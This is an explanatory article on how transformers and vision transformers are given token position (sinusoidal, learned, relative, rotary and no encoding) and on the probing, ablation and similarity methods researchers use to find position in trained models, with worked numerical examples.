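# How vision transformers and language models represent position, and how to find out

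## How a transformer is told where a token sits

A transformer is a neural network that represents its input as a collection of vectors, one for each piece of text or image, and updates each vector by mixing in information from the others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It now underlies large language models and vision transformers (ViTs), the standard networks for image understanding. The mixing step, called attention, compares the contents of the vectors without taking into account where each one came from. But rearranging the words in a sentence or the pieces of an image changes its meaning. Designers therefore usually supply position separately, through a position encoding. These encodings differ considerably in what they leave inside a trained model.

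### The parts of a transformer

A token is one unit of input, either a word piece in text or a square patch in an image. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the standard ViT, cuts an image of H by W pixels into patches P pixels wide, which gives HW/P² tokens. A 224 by 224 image with 16-pixel patches becomes a 14 by 14 grid of 196 tokens. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values, and a trained linear map turns them into a vector of the width the network uses throughout. The model also puts one extra vector, the class token, in front of the patches and uses its final output to predict the image's label.

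A token's hidden state is the vector that the model holds for it at a given depth. Each layer adds its output to this vector rather than overwriting it, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Anything added at the input, including any position information, therefore stays in the sum until a later layer cancels it or other contributions swamp it.

Attention moves information between tokens. From each hidden state, three learned matrices produce a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j give a score,

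score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the query vector. A softmax turns token i's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of all the values. So queries and keys decide how much token i takes from token j, while values decide what it takes. A layer runs several such computations side by side, called heads, each with its own matrices. The original transformer had eight heads per layer and the base-size ViT has twelve.

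A feed-forward network follows attention and applies the same weights to each token separately. It expands the token's hidden state into a wider middle layer, whose units are the network's neurons, and then compresses it again. The base-size ViT has 768-dimensional hidden states and 3,072 neurons per layer. Since a neuron processes one token at a time, it can respond to position only if that token's hidden state already carries position information.

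### Why attention is blind to order

Put the hidden states in the rows of a matrix X and let P be any matrix that reorders rows. As Li (2026), in *Position Encoding in Transformers*, a survey of the subject, writes it, attention without a mask or a position signal satisfies

Attn(PX) = P · Attn(X).

Shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way but leaves them otherwise unchanged. Reordering the tokens reorders the queries and keys, which rearranges the rows and columns of the score table without changing its entries. The softmax works within each row and does not depend on the order of the entries, so each weight still multiplies the same value as before. Feed-forward layers process each token separately, so the same is true of a stack of any depth.

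A transformer with no mask and no position signal computes the same final vector for "dog" in "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", assuming one token per word. Similarly, if someone scrambles the 196 patches of a photograph, a vision transformer with no position signal gives the image the same label with the same confidence, because its class token attends to the same patches with the same weights. The class token's output is therefore permutation invariant, while the patch outputs are equivariant, meaning they move along with their patches. Papers often loosely call attention as a whole "permutation invariant".

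Most language models get some information about order from their causal mask, even without a position encoding. The mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens by setting all other attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Its purpose is to hide the next word from a model that is learning to predict it, but it also makes order matter. The token "dog" can attend only to itself in "dog bites man" but to all three words in "man bites dog", so its output differs. Trained models can derive a position signal from this asymmetry alone. Standard ViTs have no such mask, so without a position encoding they cannot detect how the image patches are arranged.

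### Adding a vector at the input

The oldest remedy gives each position its own vector and adds it to the token's content vector before the first layer:

hᵢ = eᵢ + pᵢ,

where eᵢ comes from the word or patch and pᵢ depends only on the position i.

Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sinusoids for p. Each pair of coordinates holds the sine and the cosine of the position multiplied by some frequency, and the frequencies run from fast to slow:

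PE(pos, 2i) = sin(pos / 10000^(2i/d)), PE(pos, 2i+1) = cos(pos / 10000^(2i/d)),

with d here the width of the hidden state. For a toy model of width 8, the four frequencies are 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per position. The fastest pair goes round once in about six tokens and the slowest in about 6,300, so the pairs work like the hands of a clock: one hand repeats quickly, but all of them together pick out a position over a long range. The design also has a convenient geometry. Moving by a fixed offset amounts to a fixed rotation of each pair, whatever the starting point, and Vaswani and colleagues hoped that this would make it easy for the model to attend by relative position. That was a hypothesis about learning. Nothing in the formula forces attention to exploit the geometry.

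The alternative is a learned absolute embedding, a table with one vector per position that is trained along with all the other weights. Vaswani and colleagues tried this too and found nearly the same translation quality. Dosovitskiy and colleagues chose it for the ViT. They numbered the patches in a single list, so at the start of training nothing in the table indicates that patch 15 lies directly below patch 1. They also tried embeddings that build in the two-dimensional layout and saw no significant gain. A learned table has no vector for a position beyond its last row, so they had to interpolate the trained vectors across the new grid to run a ViT on larger images.

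Both versions put position into the same vector as content, and attention then sees the two mixed. If M stands for the product of the query and key matrices, and one leaves normalisation aside, the first layer's score expands into four terms:

(eᵢ + pᵢ)ᵀ M (eⱼ + pⱼ) = eᵢᵀMeⱼ + eᵢᵀMpⱼ + pᵢᵀMeⱼ + pᵢᵀMpⱼ.

The first term compares content with content. The two middle terms can make a word or patch attend more to a particular position, or a position attend more to particular content. The last term depends only on position, so it can make position i attend more to position j whatever tokens are there. Training determines which of these terms a given head relies on.

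### Changing the attention scores instead

For many purposes the distance between two tokens is more useful than either one's index. Shaw, Uszkoreit and Vaswani (2018), in *Self-Attention with Relative Position Representations*, built distance into attention itself. They learn a vector for each offset between tokens, treat all offsets beyond some maximum as equal, and add the vector to the key when computing the score. Later designs reduced this to a single number, a relative bias:

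score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d + b(i − j).

T5, a text model from 2020, learns one such number per head for each range of distances, with wider ranges at longer distances. ALiBi, from 2021, subtracts a fixed penalty proportional to the distance, with a different slope for each head. Some vision models use biases in two dimensions. The Swin Transformer, which computes attention within windows of the image, has a table of biases for every combination of row and column offset.

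A position bias changes how much token i attends to token j without adding a position vector to the residual stream. Rotary encoding doesn't add one either.

### Rotary encoding

Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, proposed turning queries and keys through an angle that grows with position. Take a query and a key with just two coordinates. At position m, the model multiplies the query by the rotation matrix R(mθ), which turns it through mθ radians, and it treats a key at position n likewise. The dot product becomes

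(R(mθ)q) · (R(nθ)k) = qᵀ R((n − m)θ) k,

because turning one vector by mθ and the other by nθ changes the angle between them by the difference only. Each rotated vector depends on its absolute position, but the score depends on the offset.

An example makes this concrete. Let the query and the key both be (1, 0), with an angle of 0.5 radians per step, and ignore the division by √d. With the query at position 3 and the key at position 5, the rotations take them to 1.5 and 2.5 radians:

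- query: (cos 1.5, sin 1.5) = (0.07, 1.00)
- key: (cos 2.5, sin 2.5) = (−0.80, 0.60)

Their dot product is cos(1.0) = 0.54. If the pair moves to positions 10 and 12, the angles become 5.0 and 6.0 radians, but the vectors are still 1.0 radian apart, so their dot product is again 0.54.

In the same toy case, the score falls to cos(3.0) = −0.99 at a distance of six steps but is back up to cos(6.0) = 0.96 at twelve, so with a single rotating pair of coordinates, a distant token can score almost as high as a near one. Real heads use many pairs, called rotation planes, each with its own speed, much like the sinusoids. Even then, the score need not fall steadily with distance. Su and colleagues list decay with distance among the method's properties, but Li points out that it does not follow for an arbitrary query, key and head. When the query and key are identical, the score also doesn't distinguish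 direction, so two steps forward and two steps back both score 0.54. If the key is (0, 1) instead, the score is −0.84 for a key two steps later and 0.84 for one two steps earlier. The learned query and key matrices can produce such queries and keys, so a head can learn to tell earlier tokens from later ones.

Rotary models apply the rotation in every attention layer that uses the scheme, whereas a learned table acts only once. They usually leave the values unrotated, so the rotation affects how much information a token takes from another, but not what that information is. The rotation speeds also limit length, because the slowest planes may not complete a turn within the longest training text, and longer inputs then produce angles that did not occur in training. Li reports an estimate for Llama 2, which was trained on sequences of up to 4,096 tokens and has heads of 128 dimensions, that 92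 of those dimensions complete a full turn in training and the other 36 do not. Newer models slow the rotation by raising the base, the constant in the frequency formula, above 10,000.

People took up rotary encoding mostly because it worked a little better. In 2021 EleutherAI, an open research group, compared it with a learned table and with T5's biases. In small language models, the validation loss was 2.759 for rotary, 2.801 for T5's biases and 2.809 for the learned table. At about 1.4 billion parameters, the losses were 2.173, 2.223 and 2.240 respectively.

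### Rotary encoding for images

The usual extension of rotary embeddings to images handles a patch's row and column separately. It rotates half of each head's two-dimensional planes by an angle proportional to the row and the other half by an angle proportional to the column. In a base-size ViT, each head has 64 dimensions, which form 32 planes, 16 for each axis. The attention score is then the sum of a row term and a column term.

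Suppose a head has one row plane and one column plane, both rotating by 0.5 radians per step, and the query and key are both (1, 0) in each plane before rotation. For two patches in the same column, two rows apart, the row plane contributes cos(1.0) = 0.54 and the column plane contributes cos(0) = 1, so the dot product is 1.54 anywhere on the grid. For patches two rows and two columns apart, it is 1.08, whether the second patch is to the lower right or the lower left.

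Heo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, objected to this separation because no single plane responds to a diagonal. In their variant, each plane turns by a learned combination of row and column. With equal parts of both, the lower-right neighbour in the example scores cos(2.0) = −0.42 and the lower-left one scores cos(0) = 1. This adds about 0.01% to the parameter count of a base-size ViT. The row-or-column split remains useful for research because an experimenter can switch off the row planes and leave the column planes running.

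### No encoding at all

The remaining option is to supply no position encoding, known as NoPE. An unmasked ViT would then be unable to tell a photograph from a scrambled copy. In a language model, the causal mask still makes token order matter, so the approach partly works. Dawes, Alonso and colleagues (2026) summarize earlier experiments in *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention*. They report that a model without position encoding performs worse than the same architecture with it on texts of the training length, but can hold up better on longer texts, where the performance of rotary models tends to collapse quickly. This tradeoff explains why designers now omit the encoding from some layers and keep it, or a substitute, in others.

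### What current models use

Text models moved from learned tables to rotary encoding some years ago. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* (last updated in April 2026), counts this among the modest differences between GPT-2, from 2019, and recent designs such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4. Vision models made the change later. DINO is a widely used series of ViTs that learn from images without labels. According to *What DINO saw* (2026), its first two generations used learned tables, and the third switched to rotary encoding, apparently to keep position from leaking into the features. *DINOv3* (2025), the report on that third generation, describes a custom version. It places the patches in a box with coordinates from −1 to 1 and randomly rescales the box during training, by a factor between 0.5 and 2, so that the model can handle different resolutions and shapes. Chen, Yue and colleagues,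 in *Efficient Matrix Implementation for Rotary Position Embedding* (2026), call rotary encoding a core component of transformers for language, vision and 3D data.

"Uses rotary encoding" no longer describes a model precisely. Many recent text models rotate only part of each query and key and leave the rest to compare content without regard to distance. Others interleave layers that attend to the whole text with layers that attend only to a recent window or carry forward a compressed running memory. Dawes and colleagues trace a shift in the whole-text layers of these hybrids from full rotation to partial rotation and then to none. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery* gives one recent example, the base model of the Marin project, and *LLM Architecture Evolution* (jianyuh, 2025) gives two more.

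| Model | How it gets position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Rotary, base 500,000 | Li |
| Qwen3.6 | Rotary on part of each head, base 10 million, in the full-attention layers; linear attention elsewhere | Li |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Rotary on a separate part of the queries and keys | Li |
| GLM-5 | Rotary on 64 dimensions, none on the other 192 | Li |
| MiniMax-M2 | Rotary on half the dimensions | jianyuh |
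| Marin base model | Rotary on half of each head in layers with a 2,048-token window; none in every fourth layer, which sees the whole text | Raschka |
| Kimi Linear | None in the full-attention layers | jianyuh |
| Kimi K3 | None in the full-attention layers; the recurrent layers between them carry order | Li |
| DINOv2 (images) | Learned table | *DINOv3* |
| DINOv3 (images) | Rotary over patch coordinates | *DINOv3* |

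Models that drop position encoding everywhere without replacing it are still rare, Raschka notes. Even Kimi K3 gets order from its recurrent layers, which process tokens in sequence and let older ones fade. Li's entries deserve some care because he is the survey's only author and acknowledges help from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, though he cites the developers' own reports and configuration files. He lists models such as GPT-4 and Qwen3.8-Max as unknown because their developers haven't published this information, so any statement about what "current models" do applies only to those with open weights or published designs.

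### Supplied, readable, used

Knowing a model's positional scheme tells us only what position signal it receives. We need different kinds of evidence to find out whether position can be read from the hidden states and whether the model uses it, and the answers can differ for the same model.

Researchers typically use a linear probe, a simple classifier or regression trained on hidden states, to test whether position can be read from them. To test whether the model uses that information, they typically use ablation, which means removing a component, for example by setting it to zero, and seeing what changes. Both methods also work on single neurons and on the features that a sparse autoencoder finds.

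Probes can be misleading when a model uses a learned position table. The position vector is added to the residual stream at the input and stays there unless something removes it, so a probe a layer or two later will probably succeed even if no attention head or neuron ever responds to that vector. The probe would also succeed with an untrained table of random numbers, provided the numbers were large enough to stand out from the content. High probe accuracy in such a model confirms that position is available, but it is little evidence of whether the model needs it.

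In a rotary model, a probe can miss positional information that the model uses. At the input, the hidden state for "dog" is identical at positions 3 and 300, so a probe there can do no better than chance. Yet the first attention layer already uses the offset between every pair of tokens. If position appears in later hidden states, some layer has written it there. Mannes, Maturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* that a successful probe doesn't show where the information came from.

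Ablating a position table by setting it to zero may sharply reduce a model's accuracy even on a task that has little to do with location, because the resulting hidden states are unlike any that occurred in training. Researchers check for this by ablating a random component of similar size and comparing the drop in accuracy. A null result is also hard to interpret, since the model may hold the same information elsewhere or rebuild it in a later layer. Rotary encoding allows an ablation that is more selective than most, because setting a plane's angle to zero at every position removes only that plane's positional signal and the head still compares content as before.

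## Reading a learned position table

A learned position table has one row per position, and anyone with the model's weights can compare the rows without running the model. Rotary models have no such table, so the method works only on older designs such as BERT, GPT-2 and the vision transformers up to DINOv2, and most of this work on text models is now mainly of historical interest.

Investigators mostly use two tools. The first is the cosine similarity of two rows,

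cos(pᵢ, pⱼ) = pᵢ · pⱼ / (|pᵢ| |pⱼ|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Computing it for every pair of positions gives a square map of the table. The second tool, principal component analysis, finds the direction along which the rows vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. If the first few components hold most of the variance, a plot of those few coordinates shows the shape of the whole table.

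### Image patches

Dosovitskiy and colleagues made such maps for a large ViT that cuts a 224 by 224 image into a 7 by 7 grid of 32-pixel patches. Nearby patches tend to have similar position vectors, and so do patches in the same row or column. The model received the patches as a numbered list, where patches 7 and 8 are neighbours although they sit at opposite edges of the image, so the layout in the table must have come from training.

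To see why rows and columns would stand out, suppose a toy case where each position vector is the sum of a row part and a column part, and all the parts have equal length and are at right angles to one another. The vectors for two patches in the same row or column share one part and have a cosine of 0.5, while those for patches that share neither have a cosine of 0. The similarity map for any patch is therefore a cross centred on that patch. If neighbouring rows and neighbouring columns also have similar parts, the cross blurs and nearby patches have similar position vectors too.

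Dosovitskiy and colleagues say hand-built two-dimensional embeddings bring no improvement because the plain table learns the grid anyway. They compared the schemes on a base-size ViT with a 14 by 14 grid, fitting a linear classifier to five labelled images per class. Accuracy was 64.2% with the plain table, 64.0% with separate row and column embeddings, 64.0% with relative offsets and 61.4% with no position signal. They also suggest that the grid is so small that any of these schemes can learn it easily.

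The figures fit both explanations, but they are a weak test of either, because a model given no information about how the patches are arranged loses less than three points. A task that depends more on location might show larger differences between the schemes. The exact similarity pattern also changed with the training settings, so the map from one ViT does not describe every ViT.

### Early comparisons of text models

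Wang and Chen (2020), in *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?*, compared the position tables of GPT-2, BERT (2018) and RoBERTa (2019), a retrained version of BERT. GPT-2 predicts the next token from earlier ones, while BERT and RoBERTa fill in hidden words and can attend in both directions. Wang and Chen fitted a linear regression to predict a position from its row, and a linear classifier to predict which of two rows comes first. Because they used 512 positions and each row has 768 coordinates, the regression could fit all the examples perfectly by chance, so they scored it on held-out rows.

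| Table | Average error, in positions | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 34.14 | 19.72% |
| RoBERTa | 6.06 | 7.23% |
| GPT-2 | 1.03 | 1.56% |
| Fixed sinusoids | 0.0 | 5.08% |

The similarity maps also differ. GPT-2's map has regular stripes because similarity rises and falls with distance. In BERT's map, only nearby positions resemble each other. It also has a visible break at position 128, because BERT's developers trained it first on texts of 128 tokens and only later on texts of 512.

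Wang and Chen suspect a model that sees the words on both sides of a gap can fill it using the neighbouring words, without knowing exact positions. But how the model is trained also matters. When they trained a simplified RoBERTa with smaller batches and shorter texts, its map looked like BERT's, but without the break.

Wennberg and Henter (2021), in *The Case for Translation-Invariant Self-Attention in Transformer-Based Language Models*, examined how far the similarity of two rows depends on their offset alone. If only the offset matters, every diagonal of the map is constant, which makes the map a Toeplitz matrix. They therefore measured how much of the variation in the map the best-fitting Toeplitz matrix explains. Newer and stronger models came closer to this form, and so did longer-trained versions of ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT. Training therefore pushes the table towards relative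 position, even though each position has its own vector. The link with performance is only a correlation, since the stronger models also differed in other ways.

### The GPT-2 helix

GPT-2's position table has 1,024 rows. In GPT-2 small, three principal components account for about 90% of the table's variance, and the rows trace a helix in those three dimensions. Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025), in *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, credit this finding to analyses from 2022 and 2023, and find that the helix persists in hidden states from the middle layers. The table's helix is clear in eight of nine GPT-2 models (four from OpenAI, five trained by Stanford researchers) and only rough in the largest, GPT-2 XL.

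An ideal helix has the coordinates

pᵢ = (r cos ωi, r sin ωi, ci),

where r is the radius, ω the angle per position and c the advance per position. As with the fixed sinusoids, a shift of k positions is the same operation everywhere, here a turn by ωk plus a slide by ck, so a head that looks k tokens back would not need a separate rule for each of 1,024 positions. The dot product of two rows is

pᵢ · pⱼ = r² cos(ω(i − j)) + c²ij.

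The first term depends only on the offset and repeats every turn, which is why the similarity map has stripes. The second term comes from the advance along the axis, which separates positions that are one full turn apart.

A straight line would also make shifts easy, but there are two proposed reasons why the table forms a helix instead. The first is that fitting 1,024 well-separated points on a line requires some very long vectors, whereas a coil fits the same length of curve close to the origin. The second is layer normalisation, which rescales a hidden state to a roughly standard size before each attention layer. If position were stored purely in a vector's length, rescaling would remove much of it. A circle would avoid this problem but would give the same vector to positions a full turn apart. A helix avoids both problems. These explanations were proposed after the helix was discovered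 and remain conjecture.

The helix could also be a by-product of the table's shift symmetry. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives similar curves for word vectors, such as those for the names of months. When the statistics of language have the right symmetry, the principal components are waves, and plotting any two against each other gives a smooth looping curve. The proof doesn't cover position tables, but the eigenvectors of a large Toeplitz matrix are also approximately waves, so a table whose similarities depend mostly on offset will tend to look wavy under principal component analysis. If the helix arises this way, its shape alone is not evidence that any attention head performs the rotation.

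### Norms and the space left for words

Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, measured the lengths of the rows in the small, medium and large GPT-2 models. After roughly the first 100 positions, these lengths vary only moderately. Gibson also found that token embeddings are almost at right angles to position vectors. The largest cosine between them was 0.15, for an odd vocabulary entry known as a "glitch token". Most of the table lies in a few dozen of the 768 directions, largely the ones that token embeddings use least.

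Together, these two properties limit the damage that layer normalisation can do. For a token vector e and a position vector p at right angles,

|e + p| = √(|e|² + |p|²).

If |e| is 3 and |p| is 4 at every position, the sum always has length 5, and after rescaling to length 1 the token's part is always 0.6. If |p| grew to 6 later in the text, the token's part would shrink to about 0.45, and the model would receive a weaker version of the same word just because it appeared later. Stable norms prevent this. Gibson presents this as a potential benefit of the geometry, but the benefit doesn't establish why training produced that geometry.

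The first and last rows of the table are exceptions. In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) found that entries vary far more in the first row than in other rows, and far less in the last. They suggest that the first row helps turn the first token into an attention sink, a place where heads can put attention they don't need elsewhere. The last row is probably undertrained, because GPT-2 accepts at most 1,024 tokens and the token in the last position therefore never had a next token to predict.

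### Periodicity is not universal

Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, compared GPT-2 with other text models that have learned tables. The periodic pattern appears in every size of GPT-2, but elsewhere it comes and goes:

| Models | Training text | Similarity between positions |
|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | General | Periodic, much like GPT-2 |
| OPT, 125 million and 1.3 to 6.7 billion | General | Periodic structure lost |
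| Galactica, 125 million and 1.3 billion | Academic papers | Periodic |
| Galactica, 6.7 billion | Academic papers | Closer to a simple decline with distance |
| CodeParrot, 110 million and 1.5 billion | Python code | Differs between the sizes and from GPT-2 |

Only the second-smallest of the five OPT models resembles GPT-2, so the resemblance does not simply rise or fall with model size. Luo and Love argue that training data helps shape the pattern. Their closest comparison uses versions of the smallest GPT-2 trained on neuroscience articles, in which similarity declines weakly over about 450 positions, dips below zero and then returns to zero. These versions have the same architecture as the original, so the difference must come from training, though not necessarily from the choice of text.

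Luo and Love leave open whether the oscillations help a model tell distant positions apart or are an artefact of training. They suspect that the very strong oscillations in GPT-2 could be a sign of a poor solution. The helix is specific to GPT-2's table and a few similar ones, and a model can learn language without it.

### Outlier coordinates in BERT and RoBERTa

A position table can also affect hidden states in ways that don't look positional. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, 2020) reports that a few coordinates of BERT and RoBERTa hidden states have extreme values in every layer. In base-size BERT, coordinate 557 has the lowest value in 96.6% of the hidden states. In base-size RoBERTa, coordinate 588 always has the highest value, and coordinate 77 has the lowest in 88.2% of cases.

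The same coordinates stand out in the position tables. Coordinate 588 is the highest entry in 99.8% of RoBERTa's rows from the fourth onward. In BERT, coordinate 557 is the lowest entry in the first row but is not an outlier in the other rows or in the word embeddings. The position table alone therefore cannot explain why this coordinate is extreme for every token. Luo and colleagues think layer normalisation spreads the outlier across tokens, because it applies the same trained scaling factors to all of them.

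They then trained RoBERTa from scratch with and without a position table. The version with a table developed an outlier at coordinate 81, which held the highest value in 82.6% of hidden states. The version without one had no such outliers. This is stronger evidence than matching coordinates, but the version without a table also learned its task much worse. Its perplexity, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each hidden word, was 354.0 instead of 4.3. A model that performs that badly may lack outliers for reasons other than the missing table.

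The outliers distort cosine comparisons between hidden states. After RoBERTa's first layer, random pairs of words have an average cosine similarity above 0.5, which makes all words look related. Setting the outlier coordinates to zero removes most of this similarity and did not affect performance on three supervised tasks.

### From the table to attention

The weights also show some of what the first attention layer can do with the table. Expanding the attention score into content and position terms gives one term that depends only on the two positions. GPT-2 adds a trained constant vector to its queries, which creates another term that depends only on the position of the token being attended to. Kamoda and colleagues computed both terms from the weights of GPT-2 small.

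The second term rises almost steadily with position. Since the causal mask hides all later tokens, the most recent tokens score highest. The position-to-position term has waves like those in the similarity map, but it also favours nearby tokens. When Kamoda and colleagues added the two terms and applied the softmax, the attention weight was concentrated on nearby tokens and the waves almost disappeared. The waves, though the most striking feature of the table, may therefore have little effect on this layer.

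On real text, one of the two heads examined closely behaved much as predicted from the weights. The other did not, because matches between token contents outweighed its position terms.

A head needs more than a preference for nearby tokens to pick out the one immediately before. Several heads in GPT-2 small pick out the previous token, and one in the fifth layer attends to it almost exclusively. Given the helix, an obvious explanation is that such a head takes the current token's position vector and finds the one a single step back.

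Averaging neighbouring rows of the table tests that explanation. In groups of ten, for example, positions 40 to 49 all get the same vector, so the table no longer indicates which of those tokens comes first. GPT-2 small's output stays almost unchanged with groups of five, ten or twenty, and performance starts to break down only with groups of around 50 or 100. When prompted to repeat "apple orange", the model still gives "apple" or a variant of it more than 99% probability as the first word, and it does the same for "orange" when the order is reversed. The attention patterns of the three main previous-token heads also barely change with groups of ten.

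This shows that these heads don't need a distinct table row for each position to find the previous token. The table is still useful, since the averaged rows give a token's approximate location, and averaging over larger groups does cause damage. The finer signal comes at least partly from the causal mask, through earlier attention layers. If every fifth token cannot attend to its predecessor in the first four layers, the head in the fifth layer loses its regular pattern, even with the original table in place. Comparing rows cannot reveal this signal, because the model creates it only when it processes a text.

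## Measuring position in the hidden states

To find position signals that a model creates as it runs, researchers feed it many inputs, record every token's hidden state at every layer, and look for what varies with position. They can train a probe to predict position from the hidden states, average the states at each position across inputs to remove the effect of content, or check whether nearby tokens have similar states. These methods measure different properties and can give very different results for the same model.

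### Linear probes

A probe for exact position is a classifier with one class per position. On a 14 by 14 grid of patches, it gives each of the 196 positions a score,

sᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ,

where h is the hidden state and wᵢ and bᵢ are trained, and it picks the position with the highest score. The investigator trains it on some images and tests it on others. Guessing would be right 0.5% of the time. A row or column probe works the same way with 14 classes, so guessing gives 7.1%. Another option is a linear regression that predicts the row or column as a number. Its score is R², the share of the variation in the true coordinate that the prediction explains.

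The choice of probe matters when the hidden states encode position only roughly. Suppose they reveal which 2 by 2 block of patches a patch belongs to, but nothing finer. The exact-position probe is then right 25% of the time and the row probe 50%, while the regression is never off by more than half a row and has an R² of 0.98. The hidden states can therefore contain a good deal of positional information even when the exact-position score is low.

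Probes can also pick up position from content. In ordinary photographs the sky is usually at the top, so a row probe can beat chance by detecting sky, even in a model with no position signal.

### Averaging by position

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, do without a classifier. They run a model on several thousand texts of equal length and split the hidden state at position t of text c into four parts:

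h(c, t) = μ + pos(t) + ctx(c) + resid(c, t).

Here μ is the average of all the hidden states. The positional part, pos(t), is the average hidden state at position t across all texts, minus μ. The contextual part, ctx(c), is the average hidden state over all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains of a hidden state after subtracting μ, pos(t) and ctx(c).

For example, take two texts of two tokens each, with one-dimensional hidden states: 1 and 3 in the first text, 5 and 9 in the second. The overall average is 4.5. The averages at the two positions are 3 and 6, so the positional parts are −1.5 and 1.5. The averages of the two texts are 2 and 7, so the contextual parts are −2.5 and 2.5. For the last token, whose hidden state is 9, the overall average, positional part and contextual part add up to 8.5, so the residual is 0.5.

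In real models the positional parts are vectors, and plotting them in order shows how the model arranges positions. Song and Zhong found continuous curves, often spirals, that stay close to a space of about ten dimensions. These are their averages across layers on general web text:

| Model | Position encoding | Estimated dimensions | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned table | 11.4 | 0.84 |
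| BERT base | Learned table | 12.5 | 0.78 |
| BLOOM, 560 million parameters | ALiBi | 10.2 | 0.30 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 |

The relative size compares the positional part with the hidden states as a whole, each measured along its strongest direction. In GPT-2 it stays above 0.97 up to the eighth layer and then falls to 0.08 at the output. Song and Zhong suggest that the model no longer needs position at that point because the final hidden state feeds directly into the prediction.

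Averages can also pick up content, because texts tend to begin and end in characteristic ways. But when Song and Zhong ran BLOOM on random tokens, which lack these regularities, the positional parts still traced a similar curve. Training data does affect the shape, and the architecture alone does not guarantee smooth curves. In GPT-2, a few slow waves reproduce more than 99% of the similarity pattern among positions. In a small transformer trained only to add numbers, the same number of waves reproduces about half, and the pattern is visibly broken up.

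The method's main weakness is that it finds only what position adds on average. If a model marked position one way for nouns and another way for verbs, much of that information would end up in the residual, which Song and Zhong say is not negligible. They also left out the first token, because its role as an attention sink distorts the measurements.

### Position across languages

A multilingual model could represent position differently in each language. In *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022) looked for such differences in XLM-R, a BERT-family model trained on 100 languages. They pooled hidden states from 88 languages, grouped them by position and applied linear discriminant analysis, which finds the directions that best separate the groups.

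A token's position can be read along these directions without knowing the token's language. Some views show a single curve from the start of the text to the end. Others show a ring, on which the position repeats after a certain number of tokens, or a spiral that combines the two. The directions found in one layer also reveal position in other layers, from the second almost to the last, so the later layers seem to change this part of the hidden state very little.

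Chang and colleagues note that XLM-R adds the same learned position vectors for every language, so one would expect a shared code unless training had changed it. They studied only one model and judged the shapes by eye.

### Similarity and distance

Images allow a more direct test of spatial organisation. If a model represents the layout of the grid, patches that lie close together should have similar hidden states. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, turned this into a single number, the spatial similarity-distance correlation (SSDC):

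SSDC = ρ(Sᵢⱼ, −Dᵢⱼ), over all pairs i < j.

Sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity of the hidden states of patches i and j. Dᵢⱼ is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. ρ is the Spearman correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. SSDC is 1 if nearer patches are always more similar and about 0 if similarity is unrelated to distance. A 14 by 14 grid has 19,110 pairs of patches.

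A grid of four patches, with A and B in the top row and C and D in the bottom row, is enough to show the calculation. If the hidden states are built like the earlier toy table, patches that share a row or column have a similarity of 0.5, and diagonal pairs have a similarity of 0. The last column shows the result of swapping the vectors of B and D.

| Pair | Distance | Similarity | Similarity after the exchange |
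|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B and D | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C and D | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and D | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and C | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Tied pairs share the average of their ranks. In the original arrangement, the two diagonal pairs have rank 1.5 for both closeness and similarity, and the other four have rank 4.5. The rankings agree perfectly, so SSDC is 1. After the exchange, the two least similar pairs are neighbours, and SSDC is −0.5. Of the 24 ways to place the four vectors on the grid, eight give an SSDC of 1 and sixteen give −0.5, so the average over random placements is 0.

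SSDC is too coarse to show whether a model could distinguish two adjacent patches, and it does not separate rows from columns. On a 14 by 14 grid, a model that represented only the row, with similarity falling steadily as rows get farther apart, would still score roughly 0.7.

### The patch shuffling control

Neighbouring patches, such as two adjacent pieces of sky or fur, also have similar colours and textures, so their hidden states will be similar even if the model doesn't represent their positions. Mannes measured SSDC in untrained vision transformers with no position encoding and got 0.57 to 0.64. So an SSDC of 0.6 is not by itself evidence that a model represents position.

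The patch shuffling control removes this source of structure. After the model has turned each patch into a vector, the experimenter shuffles these vectors but leaves the position signals in place. With a learned table, the first slot still receives the first position vector, whichever patch is there. In a rotary model, each slot keeps its own angles. Neighbouring slots now hold unrelated pieces of the image, so if their hidden states are still more alike than those of distant slots, the position signal must be responsible. Shuffling also prevents a probe from using image content to predict position, such as sky usually being at the top.

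Mannes applied the control to small vision transformers of about 22 million parameters, which he trained from scratch on 100 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Models trained without position encoding develop clear spatial structure on normal images, but their SSDC drops to nearly zero under shuffling. Models with a learned table, fixed sinusoids or rotary encoding keep much of their SSDC when shuffled.

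He also trained models with a position table but reshuffled the patches at every training step, so the models could not learn which part of the image each position vector stood for. Their SSDC under shuffling was also near zero. A position table therefore organises the hidden states spatially only if its rows correspond to fixed places during training.

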